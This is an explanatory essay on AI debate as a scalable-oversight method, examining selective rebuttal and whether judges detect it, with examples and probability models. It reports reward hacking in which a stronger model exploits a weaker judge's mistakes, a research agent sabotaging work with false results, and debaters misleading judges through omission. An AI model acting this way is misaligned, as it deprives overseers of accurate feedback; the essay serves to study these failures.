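# Unanswered arguments in debate: selective rebuttal and whether judges notice it

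## Debate as a way to supervise systems that know more than their judge

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor could not settle alone. Two AI models, the debaters, defend opposing answers. A judge who knows less than they do, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks one answer. Researchers mostly want to use debate for training. The debater that convinces the judge earns a reward, and researchers hope that models trained this way will learn to argue honestly.

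The method depends heavily on each debater answering the other. But a debater can answer some of an opponent's arguments, typically the weakest, and leave stronger ones unanswered. This is selective rebuttal, and a judge who doesn't keep track of the arguments can mistake it for a full reply.

### Why the judge is the weaker party

Companies train chat models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or rank a model's outputs and training makes the highly rated kinds more common. This works when raters can tell a good output from a bad one, but on hard tasks they may not be able to. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of an AI system that writes a long report on public policy or scientific experiments. A reader who doesn't understand the science has no good way to grade it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael,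 Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that raters who cannot tell true answers from false ones end up rewarding answers that sound true.

This problem is usually called scalable oversight. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines it as providing accurate feedback to AI systems during training when human judges have limited skill and time. The paper considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it with false results. Unintentional mistakes could also be a problem. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), training pressure concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

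The supervisor can also be an AI model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) note in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that AI developers could naturally come to use each generation of models to judge the next one in training. They tested a version of this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems, using a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, to judge a model with greater potential. When the judge saw only the stronger model's solutions, that model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking, and the judge's approval rose while accuracy fell. When the stronger model also argued against each solution as a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy was 74.7% rather than 72.6%.

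### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, set out the method in *AI safety via debate*. In the simplest version, two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a set limit. A human judge reads everything and decides who won, having been told, for example, to pick the agent who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning one agent's gain is the other's loss, so a model can learn it by playing against a copy of itself, as programs have learned Go. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

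Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may have known nothing about passports at the start, but each agent had an incentive to point out what the other had left out. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a web page that accompanied the paper, likens this to expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

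In the 2018 version, the agents choose their own answers and may agree. In most later experiments, researchers assign one agent the right answer and the other a wrong one so that they can count how often the judge picks the right one.

Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory. Let H be the judge, a fast procedure that says yes or no to a question q. With a single agent, the judge can say yes if some statement x exists that persuades it, which one writes as ∃x H(q, x). With an opponent the condition becomes

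∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

or in words: there is a statement x such that the judge still says yes whatever reply y the opponent makes. Each further turn adds another quantifier. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question, then a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any problem in the class PSPACE, provided both sides play perfectly. Without an opponent the same judge gets only as far as NP, which most computer scientists believe to be a smaller class.

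The ∀y ranges over every reply the opponent could make, so x has to survive the best one. A real transcript contains only the reply the opponent did make, and if that reply was poor, it did little to test x.

The proposal rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and not others. It helps the judge only if the opponent actually refutes the lie, since a liar loses nothing when a lie goes unanswered. The judge must also recognize the exposed flaw as a flaw, as Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues observe in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). Irving and colleagues had doubts about this too, noting that people judge arguments partly by whether they already believe the conclusion, and may lose track of a long debate even when they could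 check each step separately.

The paper's one reported experiment used pictures instead of language. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The classifier identified the digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When both programs had to declare their digit in advance, the honest one won 88.9% of the debates. That is a large gain, but I would not assume a similar one in verbal debate without more evidence, because the programs could not lie about a pixel and every revealed pixel stayed in the classifier's view. In a conversation, an argument can go by without anyone addressing it.

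### Turns, length limits and the comparison with consultancy

Debaters can take turns or write simultaneously. If they take turns, the second speaker has already seen what the first one said. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had the debaters write simultaneously, each seeing only the earlier rounds, because previous work suggested that judges can favor whoever speaks second. As a result, neither debater can answer what the other writes in the final round. Michael and colleagues had debaters write opening statements simultaneously and then take turns, with the judge commenting between rounds and deciding when to end the debate.

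Letting the judge decide raises the question of how long a judge should keep listening. Michael and colleagues scored judges by the formula

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gives to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The first term rewards honest probabilities. The second makes each extra round cost something, though not much: a judge who is 90% confident should buy another round if it promises to raise that confidence by two points.

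Nearly all debates also limit length. Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns of at most 100 words, to keep human judges attentive, and Michael and colleagues allowed 750 characters a turn. When Kenton and colleagues set no limit, their critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost all problems, because the judge was biased toward length. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle point. A debater with 100 words and several arguments to answer has to choose among them, so length limits cause some selective rebuttal whether or not the debater intends it.

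A rebuttal is a reply that gives the judge a reason to reject or discount a particular argument made by the opponent. Clash, a term from competitive debating, is the degree to which debaters respond to each other's arguments. Michael and colleagues, who recruited many of their participants from New York University's debate team, asked judges and debaters to rate clash for each side after every debate, on a scale from 1 ("No clash") to 5 ("Addressed all arguments"). A debater who rebuts one argument very well but ignores four others can still deserve a low clash rating.

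Researchers usually test whether the opponent adds anything by comparing debate with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer and responds to the judge, with no opponent. The researchers choose the answer at random, so the adviser argues for the wrong one half of the time. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person has to rate an expert who may be misleading them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy also has the same structure as a much more ordinary situation, in which a person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

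Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy on hard questions about short stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not. When humans argued, judges reached 84% accuracy after debate and 74% after consultancy. When GPT-4 argued instead, accuracy did not differ between the two protocols, which may only mean that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at either role.

### An example: the outage

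An invented transcript shows selective rebuttal in a plain form. The question is whether a software change caused an outage at an online service. Debater A, who says that it did, gives three reasons:

- Rolling the change back ended the outage.
- The outage began minutes after the change.
- An engineer recalls a similar fault.

Debater B, who says the change was not the cause, replies only to the engineer's recollection. B argues that the engineer is going by memory and can't say when the earlier fault happened or whether it involved the same part of the system. B then declares A's case refuted, and the debate ends.

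B is right that a vague memory of a similar fault is weak evidence, and the judge should probably give it little weight. But B hasn't addressed the rollback or the timing, which are what make A's answer plausible. B may have had a reply, for instance that traffic happened to drop just as the engineers rolled the change back, or may have had none. The judge hasn't seen the server logs and has only the transcript, in which B confidently makes a correct objection and claims to have won.

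None of this shows what caused the outage, since B could be defending the right answer badly. A narrow reply isn't necessarily a fault, either. Irving and colleagues would let a debater win by exposing one flaw. Their theory is that strong debaters narrow a large tree of possible arguments to its most contested branch.

### How well debate works for human judges

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on a subject about which people already have opinions. They selected 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Half of the 68 judges had mainstream views of the pandemic, and half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. A judge marked a claim true or false, went through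 three rounds of arguments and questions with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and then marked the claim again. The researchers kept 448 sessions of each kind.

Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, so the two protocols finished ten points apart. Most of that gap came from judges with mainstream views, who ended at 71.1% after debate and about 56% after consultancy. These judges were talked out of correct answers in 22.9% of their consultancy sessions but only 8.6% of their debates. Among skeptical judges, debate led by 4.7 points, which could be chance. The consultancies came first, and the researchers kept only 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, chosen for thoughtful engagement and well-articulated reasoning, so some of the ten-point gap may reflect better or more practiced judges. The 6.9-point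 rise within the debate sessions is more reliable because it compares the same people before and after, though a less careful group might have gained less.

Carro and colleagues avoided that problem by giving each participant a single session. The claims concerned unfamiliar science and technology, and Claude Opus 4.5 served as debater and consultant. By design, about half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The gain with debate looks bigger than the one in the COVID-19 study, but the debate judges here started below the 50% expected from guessing and finished less than eight points above it.

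## What counts as leaving an argument unanswered

In the outage debate, B answered the engineer's recollection and ignored the rollback and the timing. That transcript is easy to classify, but real ones are harder. A debater may address two points in one sentence, reply to a point in passing without naming it, or grant a point and argue that it doesn't matter. Counting unanswered arguments requires a rule for such cases.

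An argument is unanswered if it is relevant to the verdict and the opponent gives no reply to it, explicit or implicit, by the end of the debate. Competitive debaters call this a dropped argument. An argument is relevant if accepting it should move the judge toward one of the two answers. In a debate about what caused an outage, B can ignore A's remark that the outage annoyed customers, because it has no bearing on the cause.

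A reply is either a rebuttal or a concession that the argument is right. A rebuttal doesn't have to be good. Schumacher, in *New Arguments in Rebuttals*, a guidance article for the US debate league NCFCA, warns debaters that a dropped argument differs from one the other team has addressed unsatisfactorily. If B says that traffic happened to fall during the rollback, B has answered the rollback argument, even if B turns out to be wrong about the traffic. But a rebuttal does need to contain a reason, so "A's case is refuted" and "that proves nothing" don't count.

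A reply answers an argument if, assuming everything in the reply is true, the judge would have a reason to reject the argument or give it less weight. If the judge would have no such reason, and the debater hasn't conceded the argument, it is unanswered. This test works even when the judge can't tell whether the reply is true, as is normal in debate.

### Hard cases

**One reply to a group of points.** Suppose B points out that the monitoring system's clock was an hour slow, and that A knows when the outage began and ended only from that clock. This answers the points about the timing and the rollback, since both depend on the clock, but not the one about the engineer's recollection. *The Code of the Debater* (Snider, 2008), a textbook on competitive policy debating, teaches the same technique. In one example, a team proposes a guaranteed annual income, its opponents object that the resulting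 economic growth would do harm, and the team responds with eight reasons why growth is good. Snider advises the opponents to look for an assumption that several of the reasons share, such as that growth would reach the whole population, and attack it. Some of the eight are also repeats. "Decreases war" and "increases peace" are the same argument, so a count of unanswered arguments should include them only once.

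A debater can answer an argument before the opponent makes it, which debaters call a preempt. For example, B might open the debate by saying that traffic fell sharply at 2:10, which would have ended any overload. If A then argues that the rollback at 2:10 ended the outage, B has already answered and needn't repeat the point. But if A adds that traffic returned to its peak an hour later and the service stayed up, B's opening remark no longer covers the argument. WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023), the handbook of the World Universities Debating Championships, tells judges to look for preempts when they compare two teams that had no chance to respond to each other. When debaters write simultaneously, as in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, a preempt is the only possible reply to anything in the final round.

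**A reply can be implicit.** According to WUDC, rebuttal needs no label and can come anywhere in a speech, including in material a speaker presents as part of their own case. So if B never mentions the rollback but explains that the service recovered because engineers restarted the database, B has answered the rollback argument.

Readers can easily miss implicit replies. For *Out of the Echo Chamber* (2020), Orbach, Bilu and colleagues at IBM had professional debaters listen to a speech and record one against it. Some debaters responded explicitly, in a section that directly addressed the first speaker's arguments, while others dealt with the same issues implicitly. Annotators then read the original speech and three to five opposing speeches on the same topic, and tried to identify the response. Experts succeeded 92% of the time when the true response was explicit and 76% when it was implicit.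 Crowd workers succeeded 56% and 39% of the time. Guessing was also somewhat less likely to succeed on the implicit questions, but that explains only part of the drop. The annotators were matching whole speeches of about four minutes, so the figures don't apply directly to single arguments. Still, anyone who counts unanswered arguments should expect to include some that were answered implicitly, especially with untrained annotators.

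New evidence for B's answer counts as a reply to the rollback argument only if it gives the judge a reason to discount the rollback, or if B compares the two. Each debater argues for one answer throughout, so if all support for that answer counted as an implicit reply, no argument would ever go unanswered.

**"Even if that is true, it is outweighed"** is a comparison, and it counts as an answer. B might say that even if the timing fits, two regions that never received the change went down in the same minute, which is much stronger evidence than a coincidence in time. WUDC explicitly counts showing that an argument is "comparatively unimportant" as rebuttal.

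Snider gives an example with numbers. A team proposes bright flashing lights on the backs of cars. Rear-end collisions kill 10,000 people a year, existing measures fail to prevent 80% of those deaths, and the lights would prevent half of the remainder:

10,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 4,000 lives saved

The opponents can accept all these figures and argue that drivers who feel safer will drive more recklessly, causing 5,000 additional deaths. That answers the argument, and on these numbers they win. If they said only that other considerations matter more, they would give the judge nothing to weigh against the 4,000.

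An answer may address only part of an argument. Suppose A says that the rollback restored service at both of the company's data centers, and B gives a reason to doubt this for one of them. The claim about the other data center is unanswered, and anyone taking notes on the debate should record that instead of marking the whole argument answered or unanswered. If B had attacked a linked premise, one that the argument cannot do without, that would have answered all of it. A debater can also answer an argument fully by limiting how much it proves. In the guaranteed-income debate, Snider suggests that the opponents argue that a plan producing $1 billion of growth earns credit only for as much peace as that growth can bring.

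People often disagree about whether an answer is partial, implicit or missing. *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) briefly defines nine categories that researchers use to sort politicians' answers when studying evasion. A partial answer supplies one component of the requested information, dodging ignores the question, and deflection "starts on topic but shifts the focus." By the test above, a debater who deflects leaves the argument unanswered, even if the reply starts on topic.

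*SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports how well annotators agreed when they applied these categories to White House interviews. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.48 with the nine categories and 0.64 with three broad ones. The broad categories would be of little use for debates because they put implicit answers and dodging together under "ambivalent," as *PolERo* (2026), a Romanian version of the scheme, sets out. In a debate, only an implicit answer counts as a reply. Agreement on debates could well be lower, because an interviewer's question at least specifies what information would answer it.

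A debater who explicitly concedes an argument has answered it without rebutting it. The judge knows that both sides accept the point and can turn to what they still dispute. WUDC's example is a debate on whether assassination is a legitimate tool of foreign policy. The opposition argues that assassination breaks international law. The government accepts this but argues that illegal acts can still be legitimate. The opposition then gains nothing by adding detail about the law and has to show that illegality makes an act illegitimate.

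Silence can have the opposite effect from a concession. In another of Snider's examples, a team wants the government to spend heavily on alternative energy, and its opponents object that this would damage the banks. The team responds that the banks are too strong for that, and that a better financial system would replace them if they did collapse. The opponents now want to abandon their objection. If they concede that the banks are too strong, the second response becomes irrelevant, because there would be no collapse to benefit from. If they stop talking about banks without conceding this, the team can claim the collapse as another benefit of its plan. Notes on a debate should therefore record concessions separately from silence.

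An argument is still unanswered if the debater ran out of space to address it. The definition concerns what is in the transcript, and a judge usually can't tell whether a debater with a 100-word limit ran out of room, forgot the point or had nothing to say. It helps to record whether the opponent had a turn left, because an argument that first appears in the last speech goes unanswered whatever the opponent would have said. This is partly why NCFCA, according to Schumacher, trains judges to disregard new lines of argument in the closing rebuttals. Whether a debater owed an answer depends on the rules of the debate.

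### Selective rebuttal and similar moves

Selective rebuttal is a pattern of replies in which a debater passes over an opponent's stronger arguments. It doesn't imply dishonesty. To recognize it, someone has to find the unanswered arguments and also decide which arguments were strong. A judge who knows little about servers could notice that B never mentioned the rollback, yet not realize how much the rollback matters.

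The best-known fault in this area is the straw man. *Fooling the Victim* (Stevens, 2021) defines this as misrepresenting someone's position or argument so that it is easier to attack, criticizing the weaker version, and then acting as though this refuted the real one. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (Aikin and Casey, 2014) gives the example of a philosopher who reports that many people want to amend the American Philosophical Association's system of job interviews. Her colleague replies that they should reject the suggestions because completely abandoning the system, which nobody had suggested, is undesirable.

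A reply to a distorted version of an argument usually leaves the original unanswered, even though it looks like an answer. Suppose B says that A blames the software change merely because changes often cause outages, and that this is a bad reason. Even if it is a bad reason, B has not answered the rollback argument. Notes that recorded only "B replied" next to the rollback would be wrong.

Talisse and Aikin (2006), in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, argued that one form of the straw man fallacy requires no distortion of any argument. Ribeiro (2008), in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?*, summarizes the two forms. In the representation form, an arguer misrepresents the strength of a specific argument. In the selection form, the arguer picks a relatively weak opponent to criticize, and so misrepresents the strength of the opposition in general or the state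 of the debate as a whole.

In AI debate there is only one opponent, so a debater who rebuts selectively has to choose among that opponent's arguments. *Don't Feed The Trolls* calls this a weak man. A critic defeats the weakest of an opponent's actual arguments, then draws or implies a larger conclusion about the opponent or the whole case. In the paper's example, a supporter of local food says that it needs less petroleum-intensive fertilizer, avoids long-distance transport and sustains local farm economies. The critic replies that the fuel savings from transport are tiny and calls the whole movement ludicrous. The critic may be right about the fuel, but has given no reason to doubt the claims about fertilizer or farm economies.

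A weak man is thus selective rebuttal plus a claim, stated or implied, that the whole case is refuted. B did this in the outage debate by answering only the engineer's recollection and then declaring A's case refuted.

Aikin and Casey also describe the hollow man, in which a speaker invents a silly position and attributes it to a vaguely defined group, often with the words "some say." B would be using a hollow man if B claimed that some people blame engineers whenever anything breaks, and then refuted them. B would not have answered any of A's arguments, even the weakest.

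Cherry-picking means selecting among pieces of evidence. B might cite the one past rollback that failed to end an outage and omit nine that succeeded. That would be misleading, but it isn't selective rebuttal, because it replies to A's strongest argument. The judge would need information from outside the transcript to discover the omission, whereas an argument that B ignores is in the transcript for the judge to find.

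A debater can also leave arguments unanswered because the opponent made too many to address. Competitive debaters call this tactic a spread. Scott (1994), in *Debates and the Globetrotters*, named a version of it the "Gish Gallop," after the creationist debater Duane Gish. Scott, who led the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), complained that creationists could state in one sentence an error that took a biologist far longer to correct. Even if the biologist dealt with several errors well, the audience would still leave wondering about one that nobody had addressed. NCSE (2023) quotes Scott's later definition, in which the information may be "accurate or not" as long as the opponent has no time to refute it.

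A debater facing a Gish gallop, in which an opponent makes too many weak arguments to answer, can look much like one who is evading strong arguments if a judge considers only the replies. Both answer a few points and leave many others. To tell them apart, the judge has to consider how strong the unanswered arguments were and how much time or space the debater had to reply. Penalizing every missing reply equally would reward opponents for using the gallop.

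### Misleading with accurate statements

Everything B said about the engineer was true. Even without the final claim that A's case was refuted, the reply could mislead, because people normally assume that a critic who answers one argument has chosen one that matters. A judge who hadn't kept track of A's arguments might think A's case rested mainly on a vague memory.

That false belief is about the debate, and B never states it in any one sentence. Aikin and Casey (2017), in *Straw man*, hold that all forms of the fallacy misrepresent "the overall intellectual situation in an area of dispute." Checking each of B's statements against the server logs would turn up no errors. Stevens makes a similar point about distorted arguments, which can be recognized only by comparing the critic's version with what the other person said.

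According to Aikin and Casey, the only way to detect a straw man is to know what the opponent actually argued. This makes the fallacy hard to catch in a newspaper column, since readers seldom have the other side's full case. Debate judges have that case in the opponent's own words, so they can find a missing reply without knowing the subject.

The usual view, which Stevens documents with quotations from several philosophers, is that a straw man targets the audience, because people generally know what they have argued and would notice the substitution, while onlookers might not. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to the weak man. A knows that B passed over the rollback, but B only has to persuade the judge, who picks the winner. A can point out the gap if A has a turn left, but if B speaks last, the judge has to notice it without help.

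Stevens objects that the victim can be fooled too. Someone may lack the concepts to state their reasons clearly, or may have forgotten why they came to believe something. Her main example is a woman in the early 1970s who quits her job over what people would later call sexual harassment. Her father replies that every job has annoying people. Without a term for what happened, she accepts his version of her reasons and goes back to beg for her job.

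Stevens is writing about distortion, but selection could also mislead an opponent. After B attacks the engineer's memory, A might spend the whole next turn defending it. The rollback would then drop out of the debate even though nobody had found anything wrong with it.

### When selection becomes a fallacy

The main objection to treating selection as a fault is that all criticism is selective. Ribeiro asks whether philosophy professors commit the selection form in ordinary teaching. *Don't Feed The Trolls* lists Ribeiro's reasons why teachers do something that looks just like it: an argument may be historically interesting, easy to teach or available. A teacher who covers a famous but flawed proof of God's existence, and never gets to the better modern versions, has selected a weak opponent.

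Žagar (2021), in *Four Critical Essays on Argumentation*, makes a similar complaint about straw man accusations in general. He argues that nobody has the time or ability to address everything another person has said. Book reviewers concentrate on what seems important to them, and the author under review then accuses them of misrepresentation. Žagar concludes that the accusation can be a convenient response for people who dislike a criticism. A losing debater could likewise complain about a trivial point that the winner sensibly ignored.

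Aikin and Casey accept that selecting a weak argument is often harmless. In one of their examples, two people are discussing the case against gay marriage, and one brings up a blogger who argued that legalizing it would leave nothing to stop him from marrying his box turtle. This is probably the worst argument available, but she doesn't present it as her opponents' best, and dismissing it lets the two move on to better ones.

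In their account, selection becomes fallacious when the critic uses it to close off an argument prematurely and to attack the other arguer's competence unfairly. For debate, premature closure seems to be the important condition, because B could praise A's intelligence throughout and still lead the judge to the wrong verdict by treating the matter as settled. An insult to A might make the effect worse.

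Another defense of selective rebuttal works better in public controversies than in AI debate. The forum post *what are the limits of the weak man* quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who points out that the weaker argument is sometimes the prevalent one. If most people believe something for a bad reason, a critic does well to address that reason, even if a few scholars have better ones. Two debaters before a judge have no such population of believers to address. The nearest equivalent is an argument on which the opponent relies heavily. WUDC tells teams to rebut an implausible argument if the other side has based its whole case on it, but lets them skip one that is both seriously implausible and marginal, particularly when there is stronger material to answer. B did the opposite, spending the entire reply on a marginal point.

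B could have rebutted the same point without committing the fallacy by attacking the engineer's recollection and then adding, "I have not answered the rollback or the timing." That sentence is nine words long, so it fits even a tight length limit. But a debater rewarded only for winning has little reason to include it.

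## When answering only the weakest point is a fair reply

In the outage debate, B attacked the engineer's recollection, the weakest of A's three reasons, and then declared A's case refuted. One good objection can refute a case if its reasons are linked, meaning that they support the conclusion only together. The weakest reason is then usually the best one to attack. If the reasons are independent, each supports the conclusion on its own, so the others still support it after one is refuted.

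*Linked Argumentation*, a reference entry from the French research laboratory ICAR, tests whether reasons are linked by deleting one statement and seeing whether an argument remains. If someone expects Peter to be a great negotiator because he is smart and likable, either quality is still a reason without the other. But rain is a reason to expect black ice only if the temperature is below freezing.

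### Independent reasons

Suppose that the judge in the outage debate starts with no preference, so the odds are 1:1. Each reason multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that evidence is if the change caused the outage than if it didn't. Let the ratio be 10 for the rollback, 4 for the timing and 1.5 for the recollection. Then

1 × 10 × 4 × 1.5 = 60

so the odds are 60:1 in favor of A's answer, a probability of 60/61 or about 98.4%. When B refutes a reason completely, its ratio falls to 1:

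| What B refutes | Odds for A's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60:1 | 98.4% |
| The recollection | 40:1 | 97.6% |
| The timing | 15:1 | 93.8% |
| The rollback | 6:1 | 85.7% |
| All three | 1:1 | 50% |

B's objection justifies lowering the probability by less than one percentage point. A judge who believes that B refuted the whole case goes back to 50%.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the reasons are conditionally independent, meaning that once the judge knows whether the change caused the outage, learning one piece of evidence doesn't make another more or less likely. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) makes the same assumption in one of its mathematical models of debate. The model adds the logarithms of the ratios, so each piece of evidence shifts the judge's belief by a fixed amount on that scale whenever it appears.

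If B's aim was to inform the judge, B chose a poor target. The logarithm of 10 is more than five times that of 1.5, so an attack on the rollback with only an 18% chance of success would, on average, reduce the log-odds as much as a certain success against the recollection. But if B expects the judge to treat any successful rebuttal as a refutation of the whole case, B should pick the safest target.

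The independence assumption can fail. Suppose engineers usually release changes just before the evening peak in traffic and roll back faulty ones just after it. An overload could then start after a change and end after a rollback even if the change didn't cause it. If the rollback evidence has a ratio of only 2 once the judge has allowed for the timing, the combined ratio is 4 × 2 = 8 instead of 40. B would weaken both of A's main reasons by pointing out the traffic pattern.

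B doesn't always have to answer every independent reason, either. Suppose the judge will find for A only with at least 90% confidence, which is odds of 9:1. B wins by refuting the rollback alone, which lowers the odds to 6:1, but loses if it refutes only the other two reasons, which leaves the odds at 10:1. Answering one argument out of three can therefore be a complete reply, even when answering the other two would not be.

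Some cases consist entirely of weak reasons. ICAR's *Convergent argumentation* gives the example of someone who decides to buy a computer because the old one is aging, a favorite brand is on sale and a bonus has arrived. These reasons may each be too weak to justify the purchase alone. Five independent reasons with a ratio of only 2 each would give odds of 32:1, or 97%, and eliminating one would still leave 16:1, or 94%. An opponent who points out that each reason is weak tells the judge nothing new, because the ratios already reflect that.

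### Linked premises

Now suppose that the question is narrower: did the change cause the outage by exhausting the servers' memory? A's case has three premises, and the answer is yes only if all of them are true:

- The change was running on the servers that failed (probability 0.95).
- It increased their use of memory (0.9).
- They failed because they ran out of memory (0.5).

If the premises are independent of each other, the probability of the conclusion is

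0.95 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.43

B produces a log showing plenty of free memory at the moment of failure, which cuts the probability of the last premise to 0.1. The probability of the conclusion falls to 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 9%. B has again answered only the weakest point, and this time it was the right thing to do. B could even concede the other two premises, since a conclusion that requires all three can't be more probable than the least probable of them. This limits the conclusion to 10%, whether or not the premises are independent.

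ICAR credits the philosopher Douglas Walton with the practical rule. To refute linked premises, a critic has to show that one is false or inadmissible. To refute a conclusion that rests on independent reasons, the critic has to test each reason separately. A can therefore concede an independent reason without losing the argument, but not a linked premise, and would do better to give up the recollection than to use a turn defending a ratio of 1.5.

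Most real cases contain both independent arguments and linked premises. The rollback argument is independent of the recollection, but it depends on linked premises, such as that service recovered after the rollback and that nobody made another repair at the same time. Refuting either premise defeats the rollback argument but does not affect the argument from timing.

It can be hard to tell which structure an arguer intended. Yu (2025), in *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure*, discusses the standard example of a man who is said to have been swimming because his swimming suit is wet and his hair is plastered down. Readers can reasonably take these as two separate signs or as one combined, or linked, sign. Yu reviews five tests, collected by Walton, that check how much support is left when a premise is false or in doubt, or compare the premises' joint strength with their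 separate strengths. These tests can misclassify arguments with bad premises. Someone who says that an air conditioner is better than a fan because it is cheaper and easier to install has given two separate reasons. Both are false, so setting one aside leaves no support, and the test wrongly classifies them as linked.

*Against* (2006) goes further and argues that there is no good reason to make the distinction. A debate judge can avoid much of this dispute by asking whether the verdict would change without a particular point. For the swimmer, the answer depends on what else could explain the evidence. If he might have been caught in the rain, that alone would explain both the suit and the hair.

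Linked premises put a heavy burden on whoever has to establish them all. Kovařík and Carey consider a claim that is true only if each of K facts is true, where the judge initially gives each fact an even chance. If there are five facts, all true, and the honest debater has time to show only three, the judge still gives the claim a probability of ½ × ½, or 25%. The dishonest debater only had to avoid revealing the other two facts, and could do so without making a false statement or answering anything.

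Some arguments fall between these two structures and can survive a few errors but not many. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of a statistical assumption that counts as justified if most published papers support it. If a debater claims the support of 50 papers out of 99, one bad paper overturns the majority. If the debater claims 66, at least 17 must be bad for the conclusion to be false. In that case, a critic who picks one of the 66 at random has at least about a one-in-four chance of finding a bad one. With 50, the chance may be only one in 50. Li and colleagues recommend suspicion of any argument that depends on every piece of evidence being right when the judgment of each piece is fuzzy.

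### Why one flaw can settle a debate

Irving and colleagues designed their 2018 debate proposal around a single line of dispute. They contrast their rule, that one exposed flaw is enough, with competitive debating, which penalizes debaters for failing to answer everything.

Their reasoning starts from a game tree with the question at the root. Each branch is a statement a debater could make, and the branches that grow from it are the possible replies. The full tree contains every point and counterpoint, far too many for a person to read. But the judge only needs to be able to decide at the end of a branch, once the dispute has narrowed to something simple.

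Working backward from those ends gives the winner. At each turn, the debater who is about to speak wins if at least one available statement leads to a win for that debater. If both debaters always choose their best statement, they follow one path through the tree, and the winner of that path is the winner of the whole tree. Any branch that B passed over would have been no better for B. Similarly, a novice watching two professionals play Go can count the final score without understanding the moves.

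Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a count of prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are really 25. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and says 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. The first figure is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice then splits the 11 into 6 primes from 51 to 75 and 5 from 76 to 100. The last group has only 4, so Bob challenges that figure. After about seven such steps they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

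It is fair for Bob to ignore most of what Alice said. Her total is correct only if both halves are, so the parts are linked, and one false part makes the total false even if Bob accepts the rest. The debate takes about seven steps instead of 100 because nobody has to discuss the numbers that Bob accepts.

The vacation debate also has a strict rule against changing the subject. Alice can criticize Bali, but she can't switch her own recommendation from Alaska to Hawaii. She would be conceding that Bali had beaten Alaska, and would lose.

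### When the flaw is on a side issue

In the outage debate, unlike the prime count, A's conclusion can be true even though one of A's reasons is worthless. If the judge follows the rule that one exposed flaw is enough, A loses for mentioning a vague memory that B refuted.

Irving and colleagues worry about a debate in which Bob makes two points, one emotionally convincing and one less so. Alice shows that the less convincing point was misleading, but the judge may be tempted to keep believing the other. Irving and colleagues suggest that judges might need explicit instructions about this. In the outage debate, though, a judge would be right to keep believing the rollback argument after B had refuted the recollection.

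They recognize that combining several sources of weak evidence is a harder case. They suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if its author overstated it. If A says the recollection has a ratio of just 1.5, B can't win by observing that memories are unreliable, because A has already allowed for that. B would have to show that 1.5 is too high.

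Elsewhere they propose that one debater summarize all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition. The outage evidence qualifies if the reasons are independent, because their log-odds then add. But whether a challenge to one part refutes A still depends on what A claimed. Showing that the recollection is worthless disproves a claim that the odds are exactly 60:1, but not a claim that the change is more likely than not to be the cause.

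B's reply would have been decisive if the engineer were also A's only source for the timing and the rollback, because doubts about the engineer's memory would then undermine A's whole case. An honest B might have said exactly what B says in the transcript for that reason, while a dishonest B would say it because the engineer is the easiest thing to attack. The judge can't tell which B is doing without knowing how A's case depends on the engineer. B can help by explaining this, for example by saying "A has no other source for any of this", which A can dispute and the judge may be able to check.

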